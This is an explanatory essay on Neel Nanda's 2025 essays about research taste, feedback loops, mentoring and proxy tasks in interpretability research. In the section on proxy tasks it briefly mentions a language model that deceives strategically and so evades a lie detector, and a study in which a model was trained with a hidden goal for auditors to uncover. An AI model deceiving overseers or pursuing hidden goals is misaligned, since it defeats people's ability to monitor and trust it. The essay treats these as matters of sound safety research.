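# Research taste and feedback loops in Neel Nanda's essays on the research process

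## What Nanda means by research taste

Research taste is an informal name for the judgment behind decisions that no method settles, such as which problem to work on, which odd result to pursue, and when to give up. In essays published in spring 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at the AI company Google DeepMind, argued that people mostly learn taste, though talent plays a part. Researchers often speak of it instead as a gift that some people have and others lack. Nanda also argued that people learn taste faster the sooner and more often they find out whether a decision was right.

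Mechanistic interpretability is the study of AI models through their weights (the numbers set during training) and their activations (the numbers a model computes for a particular input). In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda summarised it as using the internals of a model to understand it. The field is young and has no standard method that a newcomer could memorise and apply, so researchers rely heavily on judgment.

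In *How I Think About My Research Process*, published on 26 April, Nanda (2025) divided research into stages. *My Research Process*, on mindsets such as scepticism and speed, followed a day later, and the essay on taste came third, within weeks. Nanda ended that essay by promising a fourth, on choosing a research problem, and offered impatient readers a draft of the whole sequence. The promised essay seems never to have come out. The fourth item in Nanda's list of the sequence is advice on writing machine learning papers, and none of his posts from June to early December 2025 is devoted to problem choice. The nearest substitute is a short passage on generating and ranking ideas in his long guide for newcomers, dated 2 September 2025. The gap is awkward because choosing a problem is what many people mean by taste.

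Nanda based the essays on his experience, which by then included supervising more than 20 papers. He presents the framework as one that worked for him and others but may not work for every reader. He wrote for people in interpretability and hoped the framework could also be useful in other empirical sciences with quick experiments.

### The four stages of a project

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda says a project starts with ideation, or choosing a problem. This takes taste in the familiar sense, the ability to tell which problems will be fruitful. A beginner can skip this judgment by taking a problem from a mentor or extending an existing paper.

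Exploration comes next, and its aim is to gain information. The researcher may start with a question as loose as what changes inside a language model when developers fine-tune it for chat. They do not yet know what the right questions are, and finding them can be most of the work. The researcher uses taste to decide whether something unexpected is interesting or just noise. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they are already in the next stage and feel bad about having no hypothesis.

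In the understanding stage, the researcher has a hypothesis and tries to gather enough evidence for and against it to be convinced either way. One of Nanda's examples is whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special token (a unit of text) that marks the end of a turn. The researcher needs taste to design an experiment that would give different results under rival explanations. Nanda usually imagines a world in which the hypothesis is true, works out what else would have to be true, and looks for a consequence he could test.

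In distillation, the last stage, the researcher compresses the findings into a few claims and builds a case for each that would persuade a sceptic. Taste here means choosing the most interesting account that the evidence supports and deciding what to leave out. Writing up often reveals gaps, so a project may well return to exploration, which Nanda regards as normal.

### A broad definition and its price

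Nanda defines research taste as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher through ambiguous or open-ended decisions at any stage of research. It includes gut feeling, explicit reasoning from concepts, and the ability to come up with new ideas.

Other researchers define taste much more narrowly. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a note that also proposes ways to practise taste, fellow interpretability researcher Chris Olah defined it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Elsewhere, Olah has also included choosing good approaches to a problem, and has distinguished taste from technique, or skill in execution. Even this wider definition excludes much of what Nanda counts under understanding and distillation.

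The emphasis on problems has a well-known precedent in Richard Hamming's *You and Your Research* (2008), the published transcript of a talk from March 1986. Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. A large part of his answer was that most of them do not work on important problems. He considered a problem important only if the scientist also had a "reasonable attack" on it, so a momentous question that nobody knows how to approach does not count. He estimated that great scientists keep 10 to 20 such problems in mind, and said they drop everything else when they learn of a technique that might solve one. He kept his own Friday afternoons free for thinking about large questions.

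Hamming's support for the view is mostly anecdote. He recalled a colleague, Dave McCall, telling him that Hamming's remark about important problems had bothered him all summer. McCall later became head of his department and a member of the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never again heard of the others who had sat at the same table. But McCall had also said that he hadn't changed his research, so the story is poor evidence that switching to a more important problem explains his rise.

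Nanda uses a wider definition because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so that getting better at one facet often helps with the rest, for instance because they draw on the same concepts and knowledge of the field. This is plausible. Someone who understands how information moves between positions in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, will build cleaner experiments and recognize sooner that a proposed project cannot work. But Nanda also says that taste often translates poorly from other fields and can bring bad habits with it, so his claim is only that skill at one stage of research helps with other stages in the same field. He offers no test of this, such as training people on experiment design and then checking whether they choose better problems.

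Nanda's broad use of "taste" makes the term less precise. It covers both reading a single plot, which a researcher can often check within minutes, and choosing a problem, which may take years to prove right or wrong. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. Nanda also defines taste as concerning things that are not immediately obvious, especially where feedback takes long. To that extent, "taste is slow to learn" is true by definition, and the claims worth testing are those about particular kinds of decision. He sometimes uses the term more narrowly, as in the September guide, where coming up with good research ideas is the core of taste.

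Quantifying research taste requires a narrower definition than Nanda's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development, uses the ratio between top and median researchers in value per selected experiment. This definition leaves out nearly everything Nanda says about distillation, and much else, but it makes clear what would have to be measured.

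### Four ingredients

Nanda breaks taste down into intuition, a conceptual framework, a strategic picture and conviction. To see how they differ, suppose a researcher is exploring what chat fine-tuning does to a model. She takes the activations at the end-of-turn token from one prompt and copies them into the model's run on another prompt, a technique called activation patching. The model's reply drifts towards the topic of the first prompt. She did not expect this, and has to decide whether to spend the next week on it.

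Intuition is a researcher's immediate reaction. Nanda calls it "System 1", the psychologists' term for fast, automatic thought. He feels it as excitement at unexpected structure or at a result that suggests further experiments, and as boredom or a flinch when things look messy. The reaction comes without an argument. Most people mean this part when they say "taste", and it develops slowly through repeated exposure and feedback.

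The conceptual framework is what she knows about how these models work, and it lets her reason slowly and deliberately about the hunch ("System 2"). Each position in a language model can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a token that follows the user's whole message is a sensible place for a summary. The same knowledge also suggests a less interesting explanation, that perhaps every late position carries the topic and this one is not special. Copying activations at neighbouring tokens would help distinguish these explanations. Nanda considers this framework crucial in interpretability, where no standard procedure can replace it, but is less sure how much it matters elsewhere.

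To judge whether the answer would be worth having, she also needs the strategic picture, a sense of which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as new. Nanda works on interpretability partly to make highly capable AI safe, so he asks what a piece of work would contribute to that goal, then breaks the goal into more immediate steps. So the odd result is more interesting if a summary in a known place would help people monitor how a model has interpreted a request, and less interesting if three groups have already published it. Nanda does not want strategy to override curiosity. He hopes that a researcher who thinks about the big picture for long enough will start to find the important things exciting.

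Conviction keeps a researcher going when the first two follow-up experiments give unclear results. Hamming also thought that scientists need to believe they can do important things. Nanda agrees that conviction is useful but calls it a double-edged sword, because people generally develop it long before their intuitions are correct.

His account suggests that researchers can be confident from their first project, because an idea that seems exciting and important is motivating whether or not a result has ever contradicted the intuition behind it. Developing correct intuition takes experience with ideas that failed, which beginners don't have. In the September guide, Nanda adds that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn *not* to be confident in bad ideas. Many of the people he mentors start out far too attached to a flawed idea and engage badly with criticism,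 and seeing a few of their favourite ideas fail tends to help a lot.

Nanda recommends that beginners test their confidence rather than suppress it, by writing down what they expect and why, pursuing the idea, and comparing the result with their prediction. He wants them eventually to have "strategic conviction", which means enough confidence to keep up momentum, with regular pauses in which they are really willing to drop the idea. Being badly calibrated is tolerable at first because it leads them to do more research, which gives them more evidence to learn from.

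Conviction fits a little oddly in the list because it mostly affects whether a researcher carries out a decision, while the other three help her decide well. Nanda also attributes conviction largely to personality and preference.

### Taste as a network in training

Nanda compares developing taste to training a neural network. A network starts with roughly arbitrary weights and gives poor answers. Each training step measures how far the network's answer to an example is from the right one, then adjusts the weights slightly. After many varied examples, the answers become good, though often nobody can state the rule the network follows. Nanda says a new researcher is similarly badly initialised. Lacking taste at the start is normal, and trying to force it early can do harm.

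Researchers see few complete examples of research ideas succeeding or failing, because finding out whether an idea was any good can take months, while a single experiment may give its result within hours or days. The comparison suggests that researchers can get more examples by drawing on mentors and published papers as well as their own projects. They can also learn more from each example by predicting the outcome beforehand and afterwards writing a post-mortem, a review of what worked, what failed and why. Knowing only that a project failed is of little use if the researcher cannot tell whether the cause was a bad idea, sloppy execution or bad luck.

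Nanda says his comparison to gathering data to train a network applies largely to intuition, one of the four ingredients. People can put a conceptual framework and a strategic picture into words, so a newcomer can pick them up much more easily by reading and asking experts. If people can learn part of taste from explanations, then slow feedback holds back only the rest, and Nanda does not say how large the rest is.

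A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reached a similar view through a different argument, which treats research as exploration and the experiment as its unit. On this account, taste is a set of heuristics for generating, refining and selecting experiment plans, rather than a generic capacity that people have more or less of. These heuristics are partly general models that come from experience of experiments, either first-hand or through textbooks and interviews with experts. Like Nanda, the commenter concludes that what matters is how many experiments a researcher sees and how much she learns from each.

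Taste also loses value as a field advances, a point in the comment that the network comparison leaves out. Researchers move on to problems less like the cases that formed their heuristics, and the heuristics become less reliable. Interpretability has gone through something like this. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that the Google DeepMind team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a comparable shift at the AI company Anthropic, from a long-term agenda of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A researcher who had learned to prize complete accounts of a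 model's mechanisms would have to relearn part of what makes a problem good. When a field changes this fast, feedback that takes three years to arrive may concern a kind of problem that hardly anyone still chooses.

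## How the length of a feedback loop limits learning, and how to shorten it

Nanda wants fast feedback partly because it speeds up research projects. In his essay on research mindsets, he defines a feedback loop as the process from having an idea for an experiment to getting results, and calls it tight when this takes little time. Researchers usually start a project confused and need the result of one experiment to know what to try next. Because they can't run these experiments in parallel, the length of each loop determines how quickly the project moves.

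The other reason, from the essay on taste, is that shorter loops give a researcher more examples from which to train her judgment. Here the loop runs from making a decision to learning whether it was a good one, which can take far longer than any experiment.

Shorter feedback loops can speed up a project without improving the researcher's judgment. A researcher who makes a new plot every five minutes, but never asks whether she expected what it shows, may finish her project quickly without getting better at choosing experiments. If she halves the running time of all her experiments, she still may not learn much sooner whether the problem was worth choosing, since that partly depends on what other people do with the answer.

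### Skills by the length of their loop

In his September 2025 guide, Nanda sorts research skills by how long a researcher waits for feedback on them. The last column below, which is not in his guide, shows how many times a researcher would get feedback in a year of 250 working days if she worked on one thing at a time.

| Loop | Skills | Verdicts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | 1,000, at one every two hours |
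| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | 125, at one every two days |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to change direction; recognising a bad idea without trying it | 25, at one per two-week sprint |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | 2, at one per six-month project |

Many of the quick skills have a slower, harder version. Reading a plot takes minutes, but Nanda considers it a slow skill to notice when a result only seems to support the claim.

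Slow loops also make it hard to rule out luck, so a researcher can spend years choosing problems and have little idea whether she is good at it. Suppose one researcher's choices lead to successful projects 60% of the time and another's do 40% of the time. After five years and ten projects each, there is still about a one in four chance that the worse chooser has had at least as many successes as the better one. After 125 projects each, the chance would fall to about one in a thousand, but at six months per project that would take more than 60 years.

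Nanda advises people to learn the skills with the fastest feedback loops first and to "cheat" on the slow ones in the meantime, for example by borrowing a problem. He tells newcomers to broadly ignore research taste at first, because the faster skills will give them a better base for learning it. A reader who replied to the mindsets essay recalled a similar order, becoming passable at distillation first, then understanding, then exploration, and finally ideation. This is one person's recollection, but it matches Nanda's view that ideation comes last.

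### Making experiments faster

Much of Nanda's practical advice is about tools. He recommends writing code in notebooks, where a researcher can change one step and rerun it without restarting the whole program, and keeping results in a form that lets her plot anything she thinks of. He prefers flexible tools even when they are less efficient for a particular idea, because in the early stages she doesn't know which idea comes next. He also recommends debugging code on the smallest model available and training on a little data to see whether anything happens. If a training run has to be long, she can still add tests that show early if it is failing.

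He also recommends doing quick, rough experiments before slow, conclusive ones, to maximise the information gained per unit of time. This matters most in exploration, where it is hard to tell which experiment will be most useful but fairly easy to tell which will be quick. The researcher from the earlier example, who suspects that a chat model stores a summary of the prompt at the end-of-turn token, could spend three weeks building a dataset of a thousand labelled prompts. Or she could spend an afternoon copying activations at that token and at its neighbours for ten prompts. If copying the neighbours' activations works equally well, she has saved most of the three weeks.

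Nanda wants researchers to ask how they could find out as fast as possible whether any given research direction is doomed. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan similarly urges newcomers to test their ideas against reality as soon as they can. He learned this by spending several months on an unsuccessful project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent their own uncertainty. A few months later, an engineer at the same research centre found that many algorithms for such networks, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with just four dimensions. Chan thinks he would have saved a lot of effort by trying a toy problem first.

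Toy problems are better for exposing a broken tool than for showing that an idea works. One reader warned Chan that improvements in deep learning often fail to carry over from toy examples to real ones. Similarly, Nanda's team now holds projects on tiny language models to a higher standard because the models' quirks may not generalise. This is compatible with his earlier advice as long as the researcher uses the small model to catch bugs and then tests her claim on the model she cares about.

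In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez estimates that researchers can get at least ten times as much information per unit of time by testing ideas in the quickest way available, which may be a single message to a chatbot. He treats project selection separately, so his estimate applies to carrying out a project that has already been chosen.

### Which step to do first

Nanda, Chan and Perez all point readers to *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), an essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A project often has several steps that must all succeed, and many people start with the easy ones. Steinhardt recommends starting with whichever step is most informative per unit of time.

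Suppose a project has a 10-day step with a 90% chance of success and a 2-day step with a 50% chance, and the researcher stops if either fails. If she does the long step first, she always spends 10 days and has a 90% chance of spending 2 more, so she expects to spend 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days. If she does the short step first, she expects to spend 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days. Her chance of completing the project is 45% either way.

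The general rule follows from comparing the two orders. Let step A take time *t*<sub>A</sub> and fail with probability *f*<sub>A</sub>, and likewise for B. Doing A first is better when

*t*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *f*<sub>A</sub>) *t*<sub>B</sub> < *t*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *f*<sub>B</sub>) *t*<sub>A</sub>,

which simplifies to *f*<sub>A</sub>/*t*<sub>A</sub> > *f*<sub>B</sub>/*t*<sub>B</sub>. So she should begin with the step that has the highest chance of failure divided by time. In the example the ratios are 0.01 per day for the long step and 0.25 for the short one.

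Steinhardt states the rule slightly differently. He gives two ways to measure how informative a step is. One is the time a researcher can expect to save by not having to do the later steps. For two steps, this gives the same order as the ratio. He says this measure becomes intractable with many steps because one would have to compare every possible order, but sorting by the ratio works for any number of independent steps, since swapping two neighbouring steps changes nothing before or after them.

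His other measure assumes that failures can appear at a constant rate throughout a step. That rate is −ln(*s*)/*t*, where *s* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the step takes, and he sorts the steps from the highest rate to the lowest. The rate is close to the simple ratio when failure is unlikely, but the two measures can order steps differently. He considers a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a 4-hour task with a 40% chance. The short task should come first if failures appear only at the end (0.20 against 0.15 per hour), but the long task should come first if they can appear along the way (0.23 against 0.21).

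Such precision hardly matters in practice, because researchers have to guess the probabilities, and Steinhardt sorts them into rough buckets. He expects a larger gain from looking for a quick test of every step before carrying out any of them. For instance, before setting up a huge dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. He reports that he made little progress for over a year, then finished a project every four months on average after he began working this way, though he says other changes contributed.

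The order of steps also affects how much a researcher learns. At 11.8 days per attempt, she could try about 21 such projects in a working year, compared with about 36 at 7 days. She learns from each attempt whether her idea was feasible, but not whether it was worth pursuing, and reordering the steps doesn't change that.

### Learning more from each verdict

When feedback is scarce, a researcher can still try to learn more from each result. Nanda recommends writing down predictions for this reason, since without a record it is easy for her to believe afterwards that she expected the result all along. Writing down the reasons for each prediction also helps her see which belief was wrong. For example, if she predicted that only the end-of-turn token would carry the topic, but every late token does, she has learned something about how the model moves information around that she can use in her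 next project.

He also suggests keeping a research log and writing down why each experiment seemed right at the time. The researcher can then check those reasons in her post-mortem. Nanda would spend at least an hour on the post-mortem, even after a project of a few days.

In a post-mortem she has to separate bad judgment from bad execution, which is hard. Steinhardt points out that someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work" has usually tried a tiny fraction of the ways to do X. This limits the value of rough experiments for training taste, because ten quick failures with unknown causes may teach her less than one she understands.

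In the guide, Nanda turns this into a timetable. After at most a month on the basics, a newcomer spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, such as replicating a known result and extending it. The quality of the idea doesn't matter much here, because the aim is to practise the fast skills. She then moves to sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint she does a post-mortem, and by default she moves on unless the project seems truly promising. Within a sprint, Nanda suggests trying a different approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering another project after two days.

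Sprints give a researcher many more chances to practise dropping a project, which is a slow skill on Nanda's list. But the verdict at the end of a sprint depends partly on how promising she thinks the project is, and that judgment relies on the taste she is trying to train. If she abandons a good project, she will probably never find out. She could check by occasionally continuing a project she would otherwise have dropped, though this would waste some weeks.

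### Sparse autoencoders and proxy tasks

One strategic decision by Nanda's own team took a long time to evaluate. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method for splitting a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. They hoped SAEs would make any activation readable, which would have made much of interpretability easier. The team published its assessment in December 2025.

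The researchers had plenty of quick feedback in the meantime, because they could measure how closely an SAE approximated the original activations while using only a few parts at a time. They found designs that scored better, but nobody knew what a lower error meant unless it reached zero, which seemed unrealistic. Nanda and colleagues say they learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could do what they had hoped. So a short loop is of limited use when what it measures has no clear connection to the goal.

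In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave just after the team published its assessment, Nanda said that things changed once they asked what they could do with SAEs. They began to use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. One such task tested their prediction that a classifier built on SAEs would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false. SAEs were useful for discovering things in a model that nobody was looking for, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team therefore gave SAEs a lower priority, and believes it would have struggled to reach that conclusion confidently without proxy tasks.

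A proxy task is good, on the team's account, if success at it would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the goal. Even a good proxy runs the risk described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being informative once people optimise for it. The team's example is a lie detector that scores perfectly because the models in the test openly write that they are about to lie, and then fails on a model that deceives strategically. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, objects that this doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had silently stopped tracking the goal. The objection seems right, because testing on different data helps only if someone has thought of the relevant difference, and that takes the kind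 of judgment the proxy was supposed to make less necessary.

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, wants to create feedback in fields that offer almost none. He practised on physics puzzles that need little mathematics, aiming to get 95% of them right, and reviewed which ways of thinking had helped. He hoped some of these would carry over to problems without an answer key. About two years later, he had run six workshops for around four people each. People at the first one paid $200 and valued it at $800 on average, and at $1,100 six months later, though some thought it hadn't been valuable. Arnold shelved the larger experiment he had first sketched, in which people would have tackled problems from several fields in random order. Many participants were satisfied, but their ratings are a quick and rather unreliable measure of whether they had become better at research.

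### Sloppy work and slow problems

Working fast can produce bugs and false results, and Nanda acknowledges that people can lose time overall by being sloppy. He says balancing speed and care is hard, and mostly recommends experimenting to find the right pace. He also points out that some ways of going faster, such as choosing better experiments, don't carry this risk, and he tells researchers to keep time for reflection.

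If people learn fastest from their fastest feedback, as Nanda's account of feedback loops suggests, they will tend to learn to rush. A researcher who rushes notices the benefit the same afternoon, when she has three more plots, but may notice the harm only weeks later, when a result fails to replicate, or never. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough, so the slow feedback evidently doesn't correct everyone. His remedy is deliberate scepticism, especially once a project has moved from exploration to understanding, but researchers have to impose it on themselves.

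People who want quick feedback may avoid important problems that can't provide it. In the top comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader argued that curiosity drives many of the most important contributions, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that once researchers judge their progress by measurable tasks, they pursue better scores at the expense of understanding the model.

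Nanda and colleagues concede much of this. They think the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and they want some of the field to pursue it. But they expect curiosity-driven work to be over-represented already, because researchers enjoy it, and they think people more often persist too long than give up too soon. They also argue that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one study they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it.

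Nanda's team favors short loops partly because powerful AI may arrive soon, but they argue that short loops would help even if it were 20 years away, because long-term progress would generally break down into shorter steps and research with feedback would advance faster for the same effort. They offer no data for this or for their view that researchers persist too long. Their own post includes a strong counterexample in Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which they consider unusually successful at exploratory work. Lindsey's team finds objective tasks useful for validation at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. Nanda's team accepts that Lindsey's has good reasons to relax the guardrails, but doubts that many readers do.

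How many slow ideas are kept depends on how strictly researchers apply the two-week limit. In the main text, the team recommends extending an exploration at most once if it hasn't led to a proxy task. If a great but slow idea has a one-in-ten chance of producing something measurable in any given fortnight, a researcher following that rule would abandon it 81% of the time. In their reply to objections, the team describes the limit as a check-in, after which she may continue if she still has ideas or sees signs of progress, and they allow longer periods for fields with slower experiments. This looser version would keep more slow ideas, but it relies on her to recognise which are worth pursuing.

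One critic of Arnold's proposal argued that early science often requires people to stay confused for years, and that demanding clear feedback makes them settle on a question too soon. Darwin assumed that species were permanent when he set out on the *Beagle*, and it is hard to say what quick test would have changed his mind. Another sceptic admitted that Michael Faraday was a problem for this view, because he had both excellent feedback from his experiments and an excellent sense of what to ask next. Fast feedback and deep questions can evidently go together when the subject allows it, but a researcher who works only on such subjects gets no practice at judging those where feedback is slow.

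## Learning taste from mentors and papers

A researcher who relies on her own projects to test her choice of problems may get feedback only twice a year. To get more, Nanda mainly suggests using other people's judgment. He compares a mentor's answers to the data in supervised learning, where a model trains on examples labeled with the right answer. He compares doing one's own research to slow reinforcement learning (RL), where a model tries actions and receives a reward, sometimes only after a long series of them, so it is hard to tell which actions earned it. A project's outcome also comes late and depends on many decisions, whereas a mentor can judge a single decision within a minute.

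Comparing a mentor's ratings to labels makes the ratings sound slightly more reliable than they are. A label is supposed to be the right answer, but a mentor who rates an untested idea is only predicting what would happen if someone tried it. A researcher who trains on such ratings learns to predict her mentor, so Nanda's guide also describes the process as learning a mentor's taste by imitation. Unlike ordinary labels, though, a mentor's ratings can come with reasons.

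### Rating ideas and predicting answers

Nanda's exercises draw on Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*. Testing an idea properly is slow, so Olah recommends proxy feedback, which is less reliable but orders of magnitude more plentiful. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he said the most useful exercise is probably to list problems and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10.

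Nanda also has the researcher set aside at least an hour to write down at least 20 ideas, without worrying about their quality. She rates them privately before looking at her mentor's ratings, so that her own ratings serve as written predictions. The two then discuss every idea on which their ratings differ substantially.

Suppose the researcher who found a summary of the prompt at the end-of-turn token wants to trace which parts of the model produce it. She rates the idea 8 and her mentor rates it 3. When she asks why, the mentor explains that many papers have already traced such circuits, and that another would be worth little unless it revealed something unexpected about the model. (Nanda holds roughly this view.) She can now apply the same standard to her other 19 ideas, which the score alone wouldn't have let her do.

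Ordinary meetings with a mentor can provide practice too. Nanda suggests that a mentee write down her questions beforehand, along with the answers and reasons she expects, and then follow up on any answer, question or suggestion that surprises her. He also strongly recommends repeating the mentor's reasoning back in her own words and asking what she has missed, which he calls one of his most effective tactics for learning from people. This often exposes misunderstandings.

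Some of Olah's exercises need no mentor. A researcher who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, and other people will eventually try some of the rest. Seeing someone else publish her idea can be unpleasant, but she can compare the results with what she expected without doing the work herself. These results are better feedback than a mentor's rating, because someone has actually tested the idea. Olah also suggests interviewing other researchers about how they choose problems. He suspects that PhD students who get a short meeting with a visiting researcher would learn more this way than by pitching their own project.

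### Papers as offline data

Nanda calls papers "offline data", a term for records of what others did that a model can learn from without trying anything itself. He advises researchers to stop after a paper's introduction, predict the methods and main results, then read on and work out why the authors chose differently. This offers much more practice than projects do, because there are far more papers than projects one person could carry out.

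L Rudolf L, who interviewed Nanda and other researchers about what research skill consists of, recommends making two predictions when reading a paper. The reader reads only the motivation and designs an experiment, then reads only the methods and guesses the results. This guards against hindsight bias, which he considers a risk of passive reading.

He also points out that published papers tend to come from ideas that worked. Suppose nine in ten papers report success, but only three in ten ideas succeed. A reader who always predicts success will be right about 90% of the papers she reads and 30% of her own projects. Predicting whether a paper's idea worked is therefore poor practice for choosing problems. The bias probably does less harm when she predicts which experiment the authors ran or which rival explanations they had to exclude, so papers are likely to be better for learning experiment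 design. Olah's suggestion to read the history of science and ask why some researchers pursued directions that their contemporaries ignored has the same weakness, because historians write less about the researchers who did this and failed.

Papers can also mislead by being wrong. Nanda says new researchers often assume that everything in a paper was reasonable or done for a principled reason, when even great papers contain flaws. He recommends looking for the flaws and ideally rerunning the experiments. Rerunning them takes longer than guessing the results, but it gives the reader evidence independent of the paper's account.

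### How much a noisy verdict is worth

L Rudolf L argues that taste is valuable because it helps researchers avoid wrong turns. If a proof takes four steps and a researcher picks the right move 80% of the time, she has a 41% chance of completing it on the first attempt. At 60% per step, her chance falls to 13%. He believes taste accounts for most of the gap between junior and senior researchers, and agrees with Nanda that people learn it faster by seeing more ideas succeed or fail.

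He estimates that a mentor can give detailed feedback on ten ideas in an hour, while a large machine learning experiment might take a month, and concludes that asking a mentor is about 7,000 times faster. This counts every hour of the month, and counting only 21 eight-hour working days gives about 1,700.

It also treats an opinion as if it were as good as a result. As an illustration, suppose that half of all ideas are good and that a mentor's yes or no is right with probability *p*. The information in her verdict, measured in bits, is

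1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.65, a verdict carries about 0.07 bits, compared with one bit for a perfect verdict and none for a coin toss, so it takes some 15 independent verdicts to match a perfect one. After adjusting for this, an hour with the mentor still yields about 110 times as much information about which ideas are good as an hour spent on the experiment. The comparison leaves out everything else an experiment teaches, such as why the idea failed. The figure of 15 also applies only to verdicts on different ideas. If 15 independent mentors all judged the same idea, the majority would still be wrong 11% of the time.

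The calculation favours mentors too much, because one mentor's errors aren't independent. A mentor who overrates one kind of project will probably overrate the next example of it. Suppose a learner asks her mentor about many projects of one kind, to learn whether that kind is generally worthwhile, and the mentor's errors have a correlation of 0.2. Then 15 verdicts are worth about four independent ones, and no number of verdicts from that mentor is worth more than five. The learner may become very good at predicting the mentor's verdicts while also picking up the mentor's biases.

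Nanda's own record shows how this could happen. In his guide, he warns newcomers against several fads in interpretability, including two he had worked on himself, small models trained on artificial tasks and incremental improvements to sparse autoencoders. A student who had learned to predict his ratings in early 2024 would probably have learned to overrate autoencoder projects, at least by his later standards, and asking him to rate 50 more wouldn't have corrected that bias.

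L Rudolf L infers that mentoring is more valuable in fields with worse feedback. Learners in those fields do need mentors more, but the mentors had to learn from the same bad feedback, so their judgments are likely to be less reliable too. His agreement with Nanda is not independent support, since Nanda was one of the people he interviewed.

A partial remedy is to ask people who are likely to make different mistakes. Olah recommends looking for nearby schools of research with different taste, stating their view in its strongest form, and asking where your own community has been wrong in recent years. Experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good, so a second mentor may teach you more than another hour with the first.

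### The case against listening

When Olah published his exercises, some researchers objected to relying on mentors at all. The machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that everybody had initially dismissed most of his best work. He thinks a research idea must either be ahead of others or defy conventional wisdom, and that defying it takes less skill but more courage. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students to use the years when they are free to fail and not to listen to established researchers, who have their own agendas, though he admitted that his advice could be used against itself.

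Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivorship bias, because researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. He also thought people differ in scientific maturity, so many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

The objection still points to a real problem with the rating exercise. If a learner gives an idea a 9 and her mentor gives it a 2, she may have made a beginner's mistake or found something most of the field has missed, and she can't tell which from the scores. The mentor's reasons help, because "three groups tried this and it failed" deserves more weight than "nobody will care". She can also keep a list of the ideas they disagreed on and see what happens when other people try them. After a few years, she would have some idea of when to trust her mentor.

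Olah has met PhD students who reshape their interests into something their adviser will accept. He is wary of this common compromise because it tends to produce mediocre projects and gives them little practice at judging ideas. He would rather they either move elsewhere or temporarily adopt the group's interests and try to show good taste within them.

Nanda thinks a good mentor speeds up a researcher's progress enormously, but warns that many mentors aren't great researchers, and that some have bad taste or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. He leaves readers to decide what to do about this, but beginners are badly placed to judge, since recognising good taste takes some taste. He also tells newcomers to approach less famous researchers, including people who recently wrote a good paper under Nanda's supervision, because they have more time. This advice is practical, but it means many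 newcomers will learn Nanda's taste second-hand.

### Nanda's own training programme

Nanda mentors junior researchers through MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme. He thinks that although taste is slow to acquire, it is quick to use, so a supervisor can help a lot in a short meeting by suggesting a cleaner experiment or pointing out a dead end. He describes his main role as using his taste to guide scholars while helping them develop their own.

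Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send Nanda a write-up. Roughly 32 of them enter a five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks, they work part-time on small projects and learn whatever else they think they need, and for the last two they do a full-time research sprint in pairs. About eight people, chosen largely for their work in the sprint, then enter a 12-week research phase. They work in pairs on a paper, and each pair meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. He has used sprints for years. MATS described a month of remote training for his scholars in winter 2023–24 that ended in a sprint.

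Each pair gets about 18 hours with Nanda over the 12 weeks. At L Rudolf L's pace, that would be enough time for verdicts on 180 ideas, but a pair with a paper to finish will presumably spend most of those hours on the paper. The research phase therefore offers plenty of feedback on experiments but rather little on choosing problems.

In August 2025, Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost everyone in recent cohorts, including people new to the field, had co-first-authored a conference paper. The median participant in the exploration phase considered it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

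The programme has continued at the same size. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced an exploration phase for about 32 people in February and March 2026 and a research phase for about eight from June to August. Nanda had worked with around 60 scholars by then, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

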